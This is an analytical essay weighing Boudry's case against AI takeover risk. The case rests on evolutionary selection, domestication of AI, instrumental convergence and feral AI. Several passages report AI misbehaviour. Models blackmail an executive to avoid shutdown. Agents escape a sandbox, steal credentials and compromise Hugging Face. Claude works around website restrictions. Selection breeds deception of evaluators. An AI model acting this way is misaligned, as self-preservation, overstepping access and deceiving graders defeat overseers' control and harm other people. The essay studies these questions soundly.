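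Sunstein's exception also supports Boudry less than he suggests. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed it for catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". Regulators might then do best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein says the rule makes most sense when caution gives up little, and that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He has no formula for such a choice, but he judges strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He names AI as a possible case, which puts him fairly close to Müller and colleagues.

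Sunstein does not fully endorse maximin, because a rule that considers only worst cases can ruin whoever follows it. He imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends so much on preventing the first few that it has nothing left for dangers that are almost certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, therefore restricts the rule to "realistic" threats. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) offers a related maxim, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The maxim still excludes some risks, so a person can reasonably ignore AI takeover if they put its chance at one in a billion, but not if they put it at one in a hundred.

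Boudry gives no probability in *What Does AI Want?*. He questions whether specialists in machine learning know enough biology and psychology to say what it means for a system to have goals. That is a good reason to distrust their estimates, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low. If nobody has the right expertise, the probability is unknown, which is the situation Sunstein designed his exception for. To show that the exception doesn't apply, Boudry also needs an argument that AI is unlikely to seek power.

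### What past false alarms can show

People have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong. Boudry fairly uses the precautionary principle's "checkered history" to criticise the principle, but that history is much weaker evidence about the next danger, so it is a poor substitute for the preceding argument.

Forecasts of extinction are the extreme case, since only survivors can look back on them. If a thousand planets each had a one-in-ten risk of destroying themselves, and someone on each warned of it, all the warnings would be equally well founded. People on about 900 planets would survive and record the warning as a false alarm, while nobody would be left on the other hundred or so to record that it was correct.

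Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so their record is more informative. That record is mixed. Sunstein mentions a collection of case studies in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy. Some warnings were partly right. Opponents of nuclear power expected serious accidents, and there have been some, but Fukushima's radiation harmed far fewer people than many of them feared. Boudry's three cases are all examples of excessive caution, so we cannot use them to judge how often caution is excessive.

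The economist John Maynard Keynes observed that people treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. Sunstein's AI example is the argument that AI will not produce horrific harm because earlier new technologies did not. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophe scenarios, because nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. Boudry might object that anyone can invent a scenario. That is true, which is why the scenarios need refining. A scenario is a reason to investigate, but it becomes a reason to act only if it survives scrutiny.

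### Does competition make products safer?

The history of technology may be more useful as evidence about how companies behave. Hendrycks expects competition between developers to favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that even ruthless competition need not produce selfish products, because customers decide which products survive. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. People also feared that competition between nuclear operators would lower standards, but standards rose. Boudry and Friederich add that even hostile states have no use for an AI that turns on its makers.

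The examples show that competition and safety can go together, but they are weaker evidence that competition produces safety. Courts made Pan Am pay, after 270 people had died. After a crash, investigators publish the cause and regulators can order every airline to correct it, including those that would rather save the money. Boudry himself gives most of the credit for nuclear safety to public fear of radiation and the intrinsic safety of the technology. He thinks that fear has gone too far, but by his own account it made reactors safer, and it worked largely through regulation.

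Aviation also had many chances to learn, because engineers were still there to study the wreckage after each crash. An AI accident that permanently disempowered humanity would allow no such correction. Most AI failures will be far smaller, and developers can learn from those, provided that small failures resemble the large one. Müller and colleagues doubt that testing will be enough, because evaluators of increasingly complex systems can judge only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Customers are even less able to judge safety, since they will notice a rude chatbot but not a flaw that appears once in a million uses.

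Buyers also have little reason to punish harm that falls on other people. Airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, but the smoke from a household's coal power spreads across the whole region. In Boudry's best example against precaution, German coal plants found buyers for their extra electricity while the pollution killed people. AI could resemble either industry, depending on whether its failures mainly hurt the user or everyone else.

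Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to compromise safety and release dangerous, untested products. He denies only that this is likely to breed selfish AI. He therefore accepts much of what worries people about an AI race, since a careless company can do great harm without meaning to.

### AI developers in 2026

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. According to LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, serious failures to contain AI agents came to light within a few weeks that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers are unlikely to punish OpenAI for this kind of harm because it fell on another company, not on them. But the developers disclosed their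 failures, which an industry must do to learn from accidents as aviation did.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This precaution made the tests less like real use. The suspension supports Boudry's view that companies try to correct bad behaviour in their products, though it came after the models had acted on other people's sites.

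In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Critics of competition would expect this whatever Anthropic's reasons were, because a company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that carry on. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Steven Pinker, whose scepticism about superintelligence Boudry shares. People can agree that a company has broken its word without agreeing on how likely an AI takeover is, so the signatures are evidence about Anthropic's reputation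 but not about the likelihood of a takeover.

Boudry expects companies' concern for their reputations to help keep products safe, and that concern may yet influence Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic was free to withdraw its promise to pause, whereas an airline must follow safety regulations even when a rival cuts its costs.

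## Would advanced AI want power?

A careless AI company can do great harm, but an AI takeover would require systems that seek power over people. Boudry rejects the two usual arguments for expecting such systems. The first is that AI will evolve as animals did and become selfish. The second, called instrumental convergence, is that an AI with almost any goal will find survival and resources useful.

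### Natural selection and dogs

Hendrycks makes the evolutionary case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Natural selection occurs wherever all three hold, in software as much as in animals. AI seems to meet them, because developers build many different systems, some spread more than others, and new systems keep features of successful old ones.

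In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. Altruism can evolve between relatives or between partners who return favours, but he doubts that either condition will hold for AI systems far more capable than humans.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since puppies differ in temperament and take after their parents, and temperament affects how many offspring a dog leaves. Yet many breeds have become meek because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating.

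Lewontin's conditions hold in both of the following invented cases, but a breeder reverses the outcome. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of aggressive and docile dogs, and every pup takes after its parents. In the wild, aggressive dogs win more food and leave three pups for every two that docile dogs leave. After ten generations, there are 1.5^10, or about 58, aggressive dogs for each docile one. If a breeder instead allows aggressive dogs only one pup for every two from docile dogs, docile dogs outnumber aggressive ones by 2^10, or 1,024, to one after ten generations.

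Boudry and Friederich call the breeder's method domestication, and define it as human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people control how new models are made. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, reliably breeds selfishness. But domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for killing, much as people have bred dogs for fighting.

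### Do breeders get what they want?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make almost the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But Müller and his colleagues find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as fur and milk, which don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because we have more of it.

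Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is true, but chess engines improve only at chess, whereas general ability includes understanding people and finding weaknesses in computer security. The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes a middle position. He considers breeding a better analogy than natural selection, but thinks it may fail for systems far beyond human ability. Nobody has bred an animal cleverer than its breeder, so we can't settle that question from the history of domestication.

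Müller and colleagues also object that there is no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, platforms may select for whatever keeps users hooked or gets past filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that this is selection by many breeders, not blind selection, and that medieval farmers improved crops in the same uncoordinated way. If breeders want different things, AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type. An addictive AI would do harm because of the intentions of the people who profit from it, as cigarettes do. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but in giving it Boudry concedes much of the harm that worries Müller and colleagues.

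In July 2026, Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal. When Müller and colleagues replied with their point about the limits of testing, Boudry answered that dog breeders also judged only by outward behaviour for millennia, without knowing anything about genetics. Breeding did not always go well, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous.

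A recent experiment shows how selection can produce a trait nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty AI agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

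In one market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, it wrote. The average agent at first wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth. Over ten runs, selection roughly halved the number of tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because models make more mistakes when they write out less of their working. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted upwards, so the rewording did not cause the fall.

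Boudry could point to the other market, where a wrong answer carried a 500-unit penalty and accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When selectors penalised mistakes, the agents they chose made few. But the first result shows that humans can control the rules without controlling every trait. The agents never learned the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. Getting sums wrong is not selfish, and this side effect was easy to predict, but one that made AI harder to control might not be.

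### Can selection breed deception?

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could work out how humans select AIs and then hide its motives. They answer that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. In a truly Darwinian explanation, deception and selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

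Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a reason to expect at least the deception. In this model, AI systems design their own successors, but humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, and that amount is the system's fitness. Suppose fitness has two parts, *f* = *f*ᵤ + *f*_d, where *f*ᵤ comes from real usefulness and *f*_d from deceiving the evaluators. Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit, that programs can approach the maximum of both parts at once, and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. Average fitness then approaches its maximum. Because that maximum is the sum of the highest values of both parts, the population must approach both maximum usefulness and maximum deception.

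For example, if an honest program has a fitness of 10 and an equally useful deceptive one has 13, the deceptive line grows 1.3 times as fast in each generation. If the two lines start at the same size, the deceptive one is about 190 times as large after twenty generations (1.3^20).

None of these programs needs a selfish motive, so the charge of circularity does not apply. Humans also control reproduction throughout, so domestication alone doesn't prevent the result. The result depends on whether deception helps programs reproduce. Boudry says it doesn't, because AI companies retrain models that deceive. But companies can only respond to deception they notice, so they may remove the clumsy kind and leave the skilful kind in place. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, though programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The model leaves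 out how humans would respond to what they see, so it shows how deception could spread but not how likely that is.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) adds some experimental evidence. In its trials of six language-model agents in 50 scenarios, deception consistently arose as the agents adjusted their behaviour through repeated competition. Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception requires deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. These agents don't quite meet it because they adjusted their own behaviour, but the result makes it harder to assume that competition rewards honesty.

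### Two kinds of goal

Instrumental convergence does not depend on evolution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is "dead", so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. For similar reasons, it may seek resources and resist changes to its goal.

In his essay on HAL 9000 for Human Progress, Boudry argues that this confuses two kinds of goal. An evolved creature's goals persist from one situation to the next and include a deep impulse to stay alive, because animals without that impulse left few descendants. Programmed goals are narrow and conditional. A chess engine tries to win but doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate, and language models are equally indifferent to interruption.

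Boudry wants developers to design AI that pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions, with its reward set to zero if it resists shutdown. He also follows the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that many AI systems are loose collections of models that start up for one job and then stop, so there is no lasting entity to preserve. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, likewise criticizes much speculation about AI for assuming it will behave like a living organism.

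The chess engine example is less reassuring than it looks. An engine protects its king and usually its other pieces because they help it win. It does nothing to protect its power switch because the switch is not part of the game. An agent that runs a company's computers, however, works in an environment that includes the switch and the people who can press it.

Nate Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that success at long tasks comes with goal-directed behaviour. A project that takes months will run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system can finish it only by repeatedly finding new ways to reach the same result. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", whatever happens inside the system.

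Boudry told one of his readers that intelligence doesn't automatically come with a ranking of possible worlds, and that someone must either program the ranking or breed it. The reader replied that the best machine for raising a country's GDP would be one that wanted growth, but developers can't directly give a machine wants. They can only reward and punish, so the machine might end up wanting something strange that happened to score well in tests. Whether this refutes Boudry depends on what counts as breeding. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever behaviour was rewarded, which can make the model persistent without anyone programming persistence and without any system reproducing.

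Still, an agent can be persistent without wanting power. A good employee finds a way round a late delivery but stops when the manager cancels the project. Soares explains why a capable agent would overcome obstacles, but he needs a further argument to show that it would treat its overseers as obstacles. Boudry's conditional goals amount to training an AI to distinguish obstacles from overseers. The Claude models that worked around restrictions on real websites in 2026 had not fully learned this distinction.

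### Feral AI and the proposed ban

Boudry's reassurance doesn't apply if AI goes feral, meaning that it escapes human control and copies itself, so that blind selection acts on it. He agrees with Hendrycks that such systems could become selfish and resist shutdown, and he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. Eradicating them would be hard because every imperfect attempt would leave the copies best at evading it, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. He therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

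Müller and colleagues want controls on replication too, so the two sides differ mainly on urgency. Their July reply cites studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They grant that this behaviour is not yet a product of evolution. Evolution by selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. A ban would need such a test too, and it would do little to stop accidents or criminals, the two routes Boudry expects.

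Boudry does not think feral AI would end the world. Computer viruses have spread since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A feral AI would also have to steal a great deal of computing power while security companies hunted it with the help of obedient AI. One of his readers added that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors, so an AI might stay fairly docile for a while after escaping.

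The comparison with parasites works only while AI depends on people to run power stations and repair computers. Boudry concedes that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no clever defenders, whereas domesticated AI would defend us. His answer relies on domesticated AI staying loyal as it becomes more capable, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

Friederich shares Boudry's view of selection but still worries about other scenarios. Their joint paper lists the malicious use of AI to make bioweapons, the concentration of power in a few hands, and rogue systems that seize computing power and energy. It also leaves open the possibility that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual evolution.

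### What AI systems have done

The best-known evidence of self-preservation comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested sixteen models from several developers. In one set-up, a model handling email for a fictional company discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. None of the models did so in control runs without any threat to the model or conflict over its goals.

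Boudry considers this role-play. He says the emails pointed so plainly towards blackmail that a model trained on human stories could hardly have continued the story differently. The control runs partly support him, because they show that the behaviour depended on the situation. But Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If the model had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect at least as much blackmail when it recognised the fiction.

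The comparison is not decisive. Anthropic did not assign the model's beliefs at random, and a model that writes "this is a test" may just be continuing a different story, about a well-behaved AI being tested. I think the blackmail was a response specific to its context, though it was more common when the model said the stakes were real.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 happened on real computers. A reader of Boudry's essay describes OpenAI's agents stealing credentials, moving their control channel between public services and starting a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and calls this functional self-preservation. These steps could also be ways to finish a task, and they don't show that the agents would have protected themselves once the task was over. The incident fits Soares's account better, in which a capable system keeps going past obstacles, including barriers people put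 up on purpose. It isn't evidence of a stable drive or of a response to a dramatic story.

### Appearance and harm

Boudry would say that none of these models really deceived anyone. He defines deception as sending false information for one's own benefit, so a deceiver must have an interest to advance. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no conscious intentions, but its genes have such an interest because they spread when the trick works. He thinks a language model in use has no such interest and therefore only appears to deceive.

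If that is the definition, no lie or act of sabotage by a deployed model could count as evidence against his view, however elaborate. The definition would then work like the epistemic defence mechanisms he has criticised in other people's beliefs. The definition also fits models in training less well than models in use. When a model earns a reward by fooling a grader, training strengthens the parameters that produced the trick, which looks much like the feedback that gives the moth's genes their interest.

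His role-play explanation is easier to test, because it implies that bad behaviour should depend on the cues in a scenario. It would be hard to defend if a model pursued the same unassigned aim in many unrelated settings, without any hint of a story, and gave up success at its assigned tasks to do so. The evidence against it would be stronger still if the aim survived retraining or the model resisted shutdown to protect it. Neither the blackmail nor the Hugging Face intrusion comes close to meeting all of these conditions.

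AI could do much of the same harm whatever the reason for its behavior. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and Boudry himself says that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone. He thinks role-play alone is reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

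The distinction matters more for a takeover, which would probably take many steps and meet determined resistance. A model that acts like a villain only when a scenario prompts it to would tend to abandon the effort as the scenario changed, while one with a stable aim could continue. But a long assignment from a human could also give an AI a stable aim, and then the outcome would depend on whether the AI stopped when told to.
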